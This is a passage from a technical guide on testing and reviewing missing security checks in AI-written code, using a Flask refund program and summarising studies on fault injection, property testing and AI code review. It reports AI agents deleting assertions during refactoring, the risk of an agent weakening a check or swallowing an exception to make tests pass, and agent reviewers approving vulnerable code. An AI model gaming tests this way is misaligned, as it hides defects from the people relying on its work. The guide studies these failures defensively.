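The original program sends 200, but a test that stopped after the first request would find one payment of 100 and pass. In test mode, Flask raises unhandled exceptions inside the test instead of returning error 500, so the tester has to set `PROPAGATE_EXCEPTIONS` to `False` to keep the test from stopping at the first request.

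The table covers four calls with three failures each. It leaves out the call that loads the order, because a failure there ends the request immediately. Where a timeout could have more than one outcome, the stand-in produces the more harmful one.

| Call | Injected failure | Safe result | Refund program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look for an earlier refund | Exception | No payment | Passes |
| Look for an earlier refund | Timeout | No payment | Passes |
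| Look for an earlier refund | Null instead of "true", on a refunded order | No payment | Fails: pays again |
| Fraud check | Exception (connection refused) | No payment | Passes |
| Fraud check | Timeout | No payment | Fails: pays |
| Fraud check | The text "no" | No payment | Fails: pays |
| Payment | Exception (provider refuses) | No ledger row, and the buyer can try again | Passes |
| Payment | Timeout after the provider has paid | A second request pays nothing more | Fails: pays twice |
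| Payment | Empty reply, and no money sent | No refund recorded as paid | Fails: records it as paid |
| Ledger write | Exception | A second request pays nothing more | Fails: pays twice |
| Ledger write | Timeout, row not saved | A second request pays nothing more | Fails: pays twice |
| Ledger write | Reply that 0 rows were saved | A second request pays nothing more | Fails: pays twice |

The original program fails 8 of the 12 tests. The repaired version, with its stricter fraud check and idempotency key, passes 10. It still pays again if the lookup wrongly reports no earlier refund, and it still ignores what `provider.pay` returns, so it marks the row as paid even when the reply is empty. A database rule that allows only one refund row per order would prevent the second payment. To handle the empty reply, the program has to check for an explicit confirmation before it marks the row as paid.

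Three failures per call is a minimum. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tests how agents cope with failing tools and uses seven, including rate-limit errors and replies that break off partway. A model can suggest more. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared model-written faults with those from a rule-based tool on the cloud platform OpenStack. The model-written faults led to a wider range of failures, but the rule-based tool gave more control and repeatability. A tester can get both advantages by asking a model for ideas and saving the useful ones as fixed tests.

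### Checking that the program recovers

An idempotency key can stop a program from paying twice but still leave a refund unfinished, because the key can also preserve an error. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company may store a 500 error under a key and return it for every later request with that key. In the repaired refund program, Ana's row would then stay pending however often she tried again. The scheduled job therefore has to check the payment's status with the provider as well as resend the request.

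Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured this difference in software that carries out agents' actions, such as updating a support ticket. In 100 trials, the software crashed after an action took effect but before recording it. A version with idempotency keys but no way to check the target system for what had happened never repeated an action, but it left all 100 outcomes unresolved. A test of the refund program should therefore run the scheduled job after each injected failure and check that no row is still pending.

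Checking whether a request succeeded before retrying it is not always enough either, because a request that has timed out may take effect later. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 whose post to LinkedIn timed out. The agent checked the list of posts and posted again, but the first post went through late, so the announcement appeared twice. In another case, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini took error 500 to mean that an email had not gone out, and sent a duplicate. For the refund program, the tester can add a stand-in that completes the first payment only after the second request has begun. A repair that looks for the payment and then retries with a new key will fail that test.

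### Generated inputs and a stated property

The tests so far use examples that someone thought of. In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that must hold for every input, and a library generates inputs to find one that breaks it. This takes more thought than a list of examples, and it pays when a rule covers several requests or many combinations of conditions. For the refund program, the rule is that total refunds on an order never exceed the amount paid. Hypothesis, a Python library, can test it like this:

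```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

step = st.tuples(st.integers(-10, 110),    # amount requested
                 st.booleans())            # does the ledger write fail?

@given(st.lists(step, max_size=5))
def test_never_refunds_more_than_paid(steps):
    shop = new_test_shop(order_price=100)
    for amount, write_fails in steps:
        shop.ledger_write_fails = write_fails
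        shop.request_refund(amount)
        assert shop.money_sent() <= 100
```

Hypothesis tries 100 sequences by default, and each one gets a fresh shop with one order of 100. The test counts the money that the provider has sent, since the ledger may be wrong. When a sequence breaks the rule, Hypothesis looks for a simpler one that also does. For the original program, that is a single request for 101. Once a developer adds the bounds on the amount, it takes two requests:

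| Request | Ledger write | Total sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fails | 1 |
| 100 | Succeeds | 101 |

The range of generated amounts affects how often the test exposes the bug. If Hypothesis drew amounts evenly from −10 to 110, about one two-request sequence in six would break the rule. With a range from −10,000 to 10,000, only about one in 160,000 would, because the bounds would reject nearly every request. Hypothesis does not draw evenly, but a test with a badly chosen range can still pass for months despite the bug.

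Coding agents make this mistake too. For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and had agents look for them. In a sample of misses by agents using Hypothesis, 31% came from an input range that excluded the value that triggers the bug. Another 31% came from misuse of `assume()`, which discards generated inputs that fail a condition. In the refund test, `assume(amount <= 100)` would discard the request for 101.

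The prompt also affects how many bugs a model finds. Claude Opus 4.8 found 39% of the bugs when the prompt asked for a failing test, because it usually stopped after the first bug. It found 81% when the prompt told it to use Hypothesis and cover everything in the documentation. The eight models in the main experiment were worst at finding bugs that appear only after several calls, like the double refund. They found 51% of those and 66% of the simplest ones.

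An agent can also propose the properties, though a person has to check the results. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on 100 Python packages. They reviewed 50 of its 984 bug reports and found that 56% of those 50 were valid. They had instructed the agent to test only properties stated in the code or its documentation. The rule that refunds stay within the price isn't stated anywhere in the refund program, so the tester has to take it from the list of required checks.

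Fuzzing also generates inputs, usually in much greater numbers, but most fuzzers look only for crashes. That suits code that reads complicated input, such as uploaded files. These fuzzers would miss a refund of 101 because the program completes it without crashing. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. On two compilers, two specialized fuzzers found 27 crashes, while an agent writing property tests found four different ones. Across ten programs, however, maintainers confirmed 65 new bugs from the agent's tests, and most of the bugs it found were wrong results that only a stated property could detect.

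### Deleting a guard condition

A team that has fixed the gaps needs to know whether its tests would fail if a later change removed a check. It can find out by deleting one guard condition at a time and running the tests after each deletion. If they all pass, no test depends on that guard. This is most useful for code that agents will keep editing, since agents restructuring Python code have deleted assertions without replacing them.

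The original refund program has three guards: `@login_required`, the "already refunded" check and the fraud check. The ordinary test of a 40-dollar refund still passes if any one of them is deleted. After a developer adds the amount check, deleting its upper bound makes only one of the seven bad-amount cases fail, the one for 101.

Mutation testing automates this by making many small changes to the code, called mutants, and reporting those that no test detects. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, recommends running a tool such as `mutmut` for Python or Stryker for JavaScript only on the files the model touched. If the tests are slow, it tries a sample of the mutants. Standard tools mostly change operators and constants. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) describes earlier research which found that such changes seldom affect security logic. Deleting the guards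 by hand is therefore still worthwhile.

A change can go undetected even when no test is missing, because a second check may refuse the same request after the first is deleted. The method also cannot reveal that a check was never written, as with the missing ownership check.

### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

Many of these tests replace outside services with mocks, stand-ins that behave as the test's author expects. A mock is useful only if it matches the real service. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million commits from 2025. Of the commits that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. This difference does not show that the extra mocks were unnecessary.

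It is easy to mock a failure with the wrong exception. Suppose the fraud service's library uses `requests`, a popular Python package for web calls. When a call takes too long, `requests` raises its own `Timeout` exception, which `except TimeoutError` does not catch. A mock that raises `TimeoutError` would test a handler that never runs in the live shop. Testing against a small local server that answers too slowly is safer, because the library then raises its real exception.

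The draft internet standard lets each payment provider choose how long to keep idempotency keys, as *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out. If a mock provider keeps them forever, a retry that arrives after the real provider would have deleted the key will pass the test but pay twice in real use.

Tests that a model writes from finished code have a different weakness, because the model may treat whatever the code does as correct. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 past pull requests to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests from the faulty code.

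| Result of the generated test | Share, by project |
| --- | --- |
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 8–17% |
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.4–4.8% |
| Passes on both | 41–70% |
| Fails on both | 16–37% |

Tests in the first row require the faulty behavior in order to pass. They outnumbered the tests that revealed the fault by at least 3.5 to 1 in every project, and 37–57% of them expected an exception. A team using an ordinary test generator would get worse results, because such tools repair or discard failing tests, including those that reveal a fault. Haiku 4.5 is a small model and the faults were artificial, so the percentages may not hold for an agent that tests its own work.

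The test of the slow fraud service requires faulty behavior in this way. If a developer later makes the check fail closed, that test will fail, and an agent told to make all the tests pass might restore `return True`. To avoid this, the tester should write the expected results from the list of required checks, or have a model write them from that list without giving it the code.

Some assertions accept any result except a crash:

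```python
assert reply.status_code < 500
```

This test passes a refund of 101 but fails a program that stops with error 500 because it cannot read the ledger, even though no money has moved. An agent could make the test pass by catching the exception and continuing with the payment. Every failure test for an operation that moves money should check how much money moved.

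## What human and AI reviewers catch

If no test covers a missing check, a reviewer has to notice it. Neither people nor models do this reliably when given only the code and a general request to review it. Models do much better when told which check to look for, and limited evidence suggests the same is true of people.

### How developers review an assistant's code

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched 14 of them do a programming task with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks had security risks that the instructions didn't mention. None of the 14 put a security requirement in their first prompt, although the interviews had just covered security. Only two caught a security problem that nobody had mentioned.

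One of the two, P10, was building an endpoint for updating a user's profile. The instructions asked for a request containing a user number, a display name and a short biography, and the generated code used that number to decide whose profile to change. In Flask, the flaw would look like this:

```python
@app.post("/update-profile")
@login_required
def update_profile():
    user = db.get_user(request.json["user_id"])   # the sender chooses this
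    user.display_name = request.json["display_name"]
    user.bio = request.json["bio"]
    db.commit()
    return {"updated": user.id}, 200
```

This is an insecure direct object reference, like the refund program's first omission. The safe version uses `current_user`, which comes from the login session, and ignores the number in the request.

The code matched the instructions, so checking it against them would not have exposed the flaw. P10 compared the code with how a profile update should work and saw that the user's identity came from the wrong place. The other participant, P12, repaired a file upload function and then asked the model whether any security concerns remained. The model's reply mentioned denial-of-service attacks, which P12 had not considered. Asking takes little effort, but it helps only if the model identifies the right problem.

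P10 had about two years' experience and caught a flaw that more senior participants missed. Fourteen sessions are too few to establish that experience makes no difference. The participants also knew their code would not go live, and one said the same result would not be good enough at work.

Concern about overconfidence goes back to an experiment with a much older model, OpenAI's codex-davinci-002. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that people using an assistant based on this model wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and reworked their prompts more wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities.

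Later experiments have not consistently found that assistants make code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which critical security bugs rose by at most 10% and another in which security improved, but only on complex tasks. In the paper's experiment, 44 professional developers each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot (running GPT-4o) and another without it. Copilot helped them write working code but did not make it significantly more secure. Many believed their insecure solutions were secure, even though the researchers had told them security would be assessed. A developer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the code is secure.

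Ordinary code review rarely focuses on security either. *SeRe* (2026) cites a study of the Chromium browser project in which only 1% of review comments addressed security. It also cites a study of 3,126 open-source projects that found fewer vulnerabilities where reviews were more thorough. The number of reviewers made little difference, so one careful review is probably more useful than several quick approvals.

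### Insecure repairs that agents approved

Some agent systems split the work between copies of a model, with one planning, another writing code and a third reviewing it. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied four such systems and three single agents, all running GPT-4o-mini. They gave each one 150 tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing a known vulnerability, and obtained 1,030 valid runs. In 170 of these, they confirmed that the code passed the available functional checks but still contained a vulnerability.

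| Pattern | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous call left in place | 42 | The agent renamed variables and added a length check, but still ran the user's text as a command |
| New vulnerability added | 41 | An insecure setting in a configuration file that the agent generated |
| Defence that an attacker can bypass | 36 | A check that compared file paths as plain text |
| Required control missing | 22 | A protection that the agent had to infer from the task |
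| Password or key in the code | 10 | A signing key beside otherwise correct login code |
| Other patterns | 19 | A debugging mode left on |

Reviewers can easily approve a defence that an attacker can bypass, because they see that the code contains a check. For example, a check that a path starts with `/srv/invoices` also accepts a file in `/srv/invoices-old`.

A reviewer that takes its requirements from the plan can't detect what the plan omits. In one run, the task was to prevent users from reading files outside a permitted folder. The planner listed the steps for reading a file and formatting the reply, but left out the folder restriction. The programmer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that it was functionally complete.

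Different systems also failed in similar ways. Of the 170 cases, 107 came from 26 tasks on which at least three systems left the same type of weakness. The systems shared a model, tasks and prompts, any of which may explain the overlap.

The 170 cases amount to about one run in six, but this is not a general failure rate because the researchers chose the tasks deliberately and examined only code that Bandit or a pattern-based risk score had flagged. Such tools seldom detect missing checks, so the count probably leaves out many of them. The study also counts only failures that reached the finished code, so it doesn't measure how many the reviewing models stopped. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and newer ones review code much better.

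### How many bugs current models find

The best recent result comes from CRBugBench, a set of 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models reviewed these changes without being told that they contained bugs. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments on each change, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier.

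Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the project accepted the change. That share reflects how the researchers selected the bugs, so it doesn't measure human skill. Still, human reviewers and Opus 5 caught different bugs, and together they found 82.1%. Agents did up to 25.5% worse on a company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines alone.

Agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched the code, and ran it in 8% of their steps. In one change to the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment and the change's description both stated what the code was meant to do. A comment above `refund` such as "only the buyer can get here" could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

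A reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss important bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Code Assist on 174 changes to Python projects. AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best agents in the study, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third.

Neither benchmark measures how often a reviewer rejects a safe change, and most of the bugs in them are not security problems.

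### Missing checks and false alarms

In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI reviewers detect missing checks. They recorded whether a reviewer blocked a vulnerable change and, separately, whether it named the vulnerability. They compared CodeRabbit's commercial reviewer with PRGuard, a system they built and ran with DeepSeek v4-pro.

| Result | Vulnerability visible in the code (17 changes) | Check missing (14 changes) |
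| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeRabbit blocked the change | 15 | 9 |
| CodeRabbit named the vulnerability | 13 | 3 |
| PRGuard blocked the change | 13 | 9 |
| PRGuard named the vulnerability | 13 | 9 |

CodeRabbit blocked nine of the changes that lacked a check, but it blocked six of those for a different problem. One of the six let a user resume another project's saved session by supplying its identifier. CodeRabbit objected instead to how the browser displayed secrets. A developer who fixed only that would have left the session open to other users.

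PRGuard first collects related code, including functions that do similar work. One model call then proposes a vulnerability, and another checks each step of the argument for it against the code. In the refund shop, this could mean comparing `refund` with `show_refund`, which, unlike `refund`, checks the order's buyer. Even with access to the whole project, a Codex agent never named the vulnerability in three cases where the evidence was in a comparable function elsewhere, though it blocked the change in four of six runs.

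The comparison is biased towards PRGuard because nine of the 14 changes with a missing check came from vulnerabilities that PRGuard had found while running GPT-5.5. A separate test replaced those nine with seven other changes with missing checks, for a total of 12. When the models saw only the changed lines, GPT-5.5 blocked one change, for the wrong reason, and DeepSeek blocked none. With the full PRGuard process, GPT-5.5 blocked six and DeepSeek blocked five.

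Depending on the model, PRGuard also blocked four or five of 50 changes in which the vulnerability had been completely fixed. When few changes are vulnerable, a false-alarm rate of 10% can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 changes lacked a necessary check, a reviewer that caught half of them and wrongly blocked 10% of the rest would raise 10 correct alarms and 98 false ones. The false-alarm rate may be lower in practice, because the 50 fixed changes all involved security and ordinary changes may cause fewer alarms. CodeRabbit blocked none of the six fixed changes it reviewed.

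A common cause of false alarms is that another function already handles the problem. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code reported a missing cleanup step that the calling function was responsible for.

Even so, AI review can find serious vulnerabilities that people have missed. Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard on about 80 changes selected from the histories of real projects. It blocked 19, and the researchers built working attacks for 12 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities. In one, which closely resembles the refund program's first omission, a shop looked up orders by a sequential number without checking who made the request. An attacker could replace the customer and delivery address on someone else's order without logging in. The software's maker confirmed the flaw.

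### Choosing the reviewer

A model can find faults in its own code, as it did in most cases in Blain and Noiseux's trial, and Tenzai also found self-review useful. But a model may miss in review what it missed when writing. Monperrus (2026) acknowledges this risk in *The End of Code Review*, which argues that agents can replace human reviewers. The paper recommends using several independent agents, possibly running different models, that must all approve a change.

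CRBugBench gives some indication of how much extra reviews help. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over bugs found before and after projects accepted the changes. The different models in the last row were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Type of review | Known bugs found | Cost per review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One review with the standard prompt | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| One review with a prompt asking for comprehensive findings | 62.7% | $1.59 |
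| A second agent improves the first review | 59.6% | $3.62 |
| Three reviews by one model, combined | 60.8% | $6.31 |
| Three reviews by different models, combined | 59.8% | $6.24 |

Asking for more findings helped more than adding reviewers, and cost less. It made no such difference for Opus 5, which already reported more findings by default. Using different models did not clearly help, but the experiment did not have models review their own code, so it can't show whether they miss the same problems in review that they missed while writing.

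A sensible minimum is to start the review in a new session, without the coding agent's explanation of why its code is correct. Using a different model for the review is a reasonable precaution for code that handles money or permissions.

### Writing the review request

AI reviewers can catch far more missing logic when they are told what to look for. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, removed one branch of logic from each of 15 correct patches. GPT-4.1 rejected 53% of the damaged patches, and all of them when the researchers told it what was missing. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, went from 7% to 100%.

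The researchers knew what they had removed, but a real reviewer doesn't know what is missing. When GPT-4.1 received unchecked suggestions from software about what real patches might be missing, it rejected 91% of the faulty patches in a set of 32, but also 86% of the acceptable ones. The items in a request should therefore come from the list of required checks, and the model should have to give evidence for each answer.

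A vague request for the refund program might be:

```text
Review this code for bugs and security problems.
```

A specific one gives the shop's rules and says what counts as an answer:

```text
Review the function refund and the code it depends on. Treat comments
and the change's description as claims to verify.

For each rule, the reviewer should name the line that enforces it or describe a request or failure that breaks it. If the answer depends on something they cannot see, such as a gateway, they should write "unknown".

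1. Only the order's buyer may request a refund.
2. The amount is a whole number of dollars, from 1 to the price paid.
3. No money moves unless the fraud service approves the refund,
   including when the service is slow or down.
4. If recording a payment fails, a second request pays nothing more.
5. A customer may send at most five refund requests an hour.

Compare refund with the other functions that load an order.

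For each broken rule, write a test that fails on the current code
because of that problem. Do not change the program.

Then review the code again without the rules, and list anything else
you find separately.
```

The answer "unknown" matters most for the fifth rule, because a gateway could enforce the limit. The final instruction makes the model less likely to look only for the five listed problems.

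For the first rule, a good answer would point out the missing ownership check and include a test that fails because Ben can get Ana's order refunded. The person reading the review should run the test and check that it fails for that reason, because a misspelled address or missing test data would also make it fail.

To measure how reliable such tests are, Guo and colleagues had a model write tests for requested behaviour and kept only those that failed before the agent's patch. Rejecting the patch was right 82% of the time when a test still failed afterwards, but accepting it was right only 30% of the time when the test passed. The tests are therefore better at exposing problems than at showing that code is correct. The model should also report suspected problems for which it can't write a test, such as a gap that depends on the live gateway, so that a person can investigate them.

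A team can test a reviewer before relying on it by asking it to review the repaired refund program and copies of it that each have one check removed. The reviewer should name the missing check in each copy and raise no objection to the complete version. PRGuard's decision changed between two runs in up to a quarter of cases, so the team should repeat each review several times.

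## Prompting for the missing checks and repairing them

Including a check when the code is first generated takes less work than adding it after a reviewer finds it missing. A developer can encourage the model to do this by adding a general security paragraph to the prompt or by listing requirements specific to the task. The model can also repair the code after a review or test exposes the gap. In the available experiments, the general paragraph mostly improved standard settings such as headers and cookies. Task-specific requirements produced more checks, some of them unwanted. Repairs were least reliable when the model had to add a check that the code had never contained.

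### A general security paragraph

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, measured how adding a security paragraph to the prompt affects complete web applications. The experiment used 100 specifications, ranging from a page that greets a visitor by name to platforms with several user roles. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each built every application twice, once from a prompt that described only the features and once with the paragraph added, for a total of 400 applications. The paragraph, which was the same each time, required OWASP Top 10 practices and named specific protections, including hashed passwords, input validation, secure cookies, security headers and access control that limits users to their own data.

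Andročec ran the same set of scanners on all 400 applications and removed findings that probably came from the test setup. The average fell from 20.1 findings per application without the paragraph to 13.5 with it.

A rate ratio is one such average divided by the other, here 13.5 divided by 20.1, or 0.67. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Andročec's statistical model, which adjusts for the agent, the programming language and the complexity of the application, gives 0.65, or 35% fewer findings. The 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 0.71, so the data are compatible with a reduction of 29% to 40%. These figures are for Claude Code, and the ratio for Codex was 0.69.

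The interval covers only statistical uncertainty. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of the findings, and most of the reduction was in missing headers, cookie settings and overly informative defaults. Suppose a scanner reports 20 findings in the refund shop, seven of them about headers and cookies. An agent that corrects those seven leaves 13, a ratio of 0.65, but a customer can still request a refund of 10,000 on an order of 100. Adding the missing upper bound would not change the count, because no standard scanner rule reports it. The paragraph required ownership checks, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the agents wrote them correctly.

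There was some improvement in more serious problems too. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications declared, from 3.2 to 6.3 on average with Claude Code and from 3.0 to 6.5 with Codex. High-severity warnings about known vulnerabilities in those packages rose from 198 to 344. Warnings per package did not rise, so the increase came from the agents using more packages rather than choosing worse ones.

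Some of the additions were unnecessary. Even the greeting page came with an instruction to hash passwords. Among 38 pairs of Node.js applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 36 applications built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 built without it. Developers should therefore leave out requirements that don't apply. They should also name the packages to use. Twelve applications met the requirements with packages that needed no extra build tools, and none had a high-severity package warning. All 67 applications that used at least one of the heavier packages had at least one such warning. The agents chose the packages themselves, so this comparison was not a controlled test and is only suggestive.

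Andročec did not test a paragraph of the same length on another subject, so a longer prompt might have had some effect whatever it contained. The result may also apply only to new applications, where the agent is still choosing the settings. Hints about the vulnerability barely helped the agents in SusVibes, which worked on existing projects.

### Requirements chosen for the task

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) tested a more selective approach. Software compared the text of each task with a security manual and returned the requirements that seemed relevant, but no code. The model was then given those requirements and wrote the program.

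Farinha used two benchmarks, DualGauge and BaxBench. DualGauge consists of short Python tasks, and another model grades the test results. BaxBench runs functional tests and real attacks against complete server programs. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, wrote the code for 59 DualGauge tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 28 BaxBench programs in the main run.

| Result | Without requirements | With requirements |
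| --- | --- | --- |
| DualGauge: passed all security tests | 44.1% | 78.0% |
| DualGauge: passed all functional tests | 42.4% | 33.9% |
| DualGauge: passed both | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| BaxBench: worked | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| BaxBench: working programs that no attack broke | 17 of 26 (65%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |

The rise from 65% to 86% on BaxBench came mainly from fewer programs working. The number of working, secure programs rose only from 17 to 18. When the prompt instead named the weaknesses that the attacks would target, 23 programs were both working and secure. On DualGauge, the number of tasks that passed both kinds of test rose from 12 to 18, which could be due to chance.

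One DualGauge task shows a useful check that the requirements produced. The model had to write a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number and raises an error for negative input, non-integers and conditions that could cause an infinite loop. Without the requirements, it checked the type and sign of `n` but set no upper bound. A security test then asked for number 10¹⁵, and the function ran until the test software stopped it after 60 seconds. With the requirements, the model added this guard:

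```python
if n > 100_000:
    raise FibonacciInputError("Invalid input.")
```

The same test now finished in 190 milliseconds. The grading model had passed both versions, so the benchmark's score did not reflect the improvement. The requirements did not mention a limit of 100,000. The model that wrote the code chose that number after reading a general requirement about controlled failure, and a user who needed the 200,000th Fibonacci number would get an error. For a refund, a guess like this isn't good enough, so the prompt has to state the limit.

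The requirements also made other controls more common. Of the 28 BaxBench programs, 16 had some form of rate or resource limit and 25 had a general exception handler, compared with none of the programs written without requirements. Farinha counted these by searching the text, which shows that a control is present but not that it works.

Farinha wrote the security manual and was the only person who judged why programs failed. The selected requirements also had gaps. In one scenario, none of the 41 covered slow regular expressions, and the program failed the test for them.

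### When a check is too strict

A BaxBench login service shows what an unnecessary check can cost. Its specification listed two fields for a login request, email and password. Following an instruction to reject unknown fields, the model wrote:

```python
class LoginRequest(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid")
```

The functional test tried to log in with an email, a password and a name. The program rejected the undeclared name and replied with error 401, so a user with the right password could not log in. One of the three security tests tried to log in the same way and ended without a result. The version written without the requirements accepted the login, and no attack on it succeeded.

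In a real shop, an older phone app might send a field that the server no longer uses. Rejecting the request would lock out everyone who had not updated the app, and a 401 would suggest they had mistyped their password. Ignoring the field would be just as safe, because the login code uses only the email and password.

Some of the other programs failed for better reasons. One rejected the test's password, `pass1`, because it required at least eight characters. That rule is sensible for new accounts, but if a shop applied it at login, customers with older, shorter passwords could no longer get in to change them. A developer who adds a check should therefore also test the valid requests it might block.

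### Keeping security rules with the project

Constitutional spec-driven development keeps the requirements in a versioned file, called a constitution, and every specification, plan and coding task must comply with it. *Constitutional Spec-Driven Development* (Marri, 2026) demonstrates the method on a banking application with 15 security rules.

At first, Claude wrote a function that fetched an account by its number alone, so any logged-in customer could read any account. One of the rules required every access to verify the user's permissions. Marri rejected the code and had Claude write it again with a reference to that rule. The new version takes the customer's identity as well as the account number, and contains this check:

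```python
if account.customer_id != customer_id:
    raise AuthorizationError("Not authorized to access this account")
```

Marri also built the application without the rules and counted 11 security violations, compared with 3 in the version built with the rules. One developer built both versions of one project, so practice or a hope that the method would work could explain part of the difference. The example shows that a written rule can lead a model to correct a missing ownership check, but the experiment is too small to show how often this happens.

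A rule that works in one function may have no effect in the next. Marri prints a corrected function for transferring money that rejects invalid amounts and checks the balance. But the function isn't given the logged-in customer's identity, so it can't check whether that customer owns the account the money comes from. Unless another part of the program makes that check, a customer could transfer money out of someone else's account. Marri acknowledges that the method doesn't address flaws in business logic, so it wouldn't fix a missing refund limit unless someone added a rule for it.

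Marri's project also offers some support for selecting requirements. When a prompt contained only the three to five relevant rules, the code complied with 96% of them, compared with 78% when the prompt contained all 15.

### Repair after a finding

Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, compared four ways to improve insecure code. They had five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, complete ten short programs in four languages. Three of the methods changed the prompt, and the fourth, fine-tuning, trained the model further on secure examples. The table averages the results across models, and the severity column weights each weakness by how serious it is.

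| Method | Reduction in total severity | Reduction in programs with a weakness | Scenarios with new weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show the model its insecure code and tell it not to repeat it | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| Give it a list of security instructions | 44% | 36% | 23% |
| Have it write its own security prompt first | 60% | 46% | 20% |
| Fine-tune it on secure examples | 80% | 65% | 11% |

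Fine-tuning had an unfair advantage because the training examples were secure completions of the same ten programs. The 80% is therefore weak evidence of how a fine-tuned model would handle an unfamiliar project. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues also scored the code without running it, so a repair that broke the program could still count as an improvement.

Missing input validation and missing rate limits were among the hardest weaknesses to remove. Even the best prompting method reduced each by at most half, though it eliminated SQL injection. Some repairs caused new problems. For example, a model might validate a user's text with a regular expression so slow that an attacker could tie up the server with a carefully chosen input.

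A second experiment helps explain why missing checks are hard to repair. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, Rashidi (2026) gave models short programs with one known vulnerability each and told them to fix it. Of 131 repairs, 77% removed the insecure code and added the right protection. Another 16% removed the insecure code without adding the protection. An example would be removing a weak password hash without adding a strong one. The models did best when they could swap one library function for another, and worst when they had to add a check, such as whether a file path stays inside its folder. Rashidi scored the repairs by searching for text patterns, so the count may miss some valid repairs written in an unusual way.

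A model could make the same mistake with the refund program. If told to stop negative refunds, it might write `amount = abs(int(request.json["amount"]))`. The program would then pay 40 on a request for −40, and it would still accept a request for 10,000. The instruction should state the whole rule, that a refund must be between 1 and the price paid.

Sending a scanner's findings back to the model until they disappear is an unreliable way to make code secure. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) tried this with four models and found that it reduced the scanner's security findings per thousand lines by 61% to 65%. But on separate security tests, the repaired code did no better than code chosen by having the model write four versions and using software to pick the one that scored best. The repaired code also scored up to 10 percentage points lower on one common test of correctness, though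 not on newer programming contests.

### Exception handlers that suit the project

Writing a good handler requires knowing which exceptions an operation can raise. RobGen's repairs only prompted the model to add a condition, without giving it that information. *CatchAll* provides it for Java code in Android apps, in five steps.

1. Software searches about 3,200 existing projects and records which exceptions programmers caught around each function.
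2. For the code that needs a handler, it traces the calls through the project's other files.
3. It looks up the functions in that trace, and the model chooses the most likely exception from the results.
4. It finds about 20 similar handlers in other projects, and the model turns them into a general pattern.
5. The model fills in the pattern with the project's own variables and functions.

In one example from the WordPress app, the code reads text from an editor through a chain of four functions in several files. The last function can raise an exception, but you can't tell that from the first line alone. *CatchAll* found the source of the exception and wrote a handler that gets the text another way.

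With GPT-4o, 29% of the handlers passed the projects' tests, compared with 13% when the model saw only the code and 25% with the best competing tool. Without the record of functions and exceptions, 9% passed. The evaluation used only 100 test cases from four apps.

The method also can't determine how the business wants a failure handled. A typical pattern logs the exception and substitutes a default value. That may suit a text editor but not a fraud check, so the developer has to specify the response as well as the exception.

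### A prompt for the refund program

The prompt below states the shop's rules and the response to each failure. It assumes that the payment provider supports idempotency keys.

```text
Write the function for POST /orders/{id}/refund in our Flask shop.

Rules
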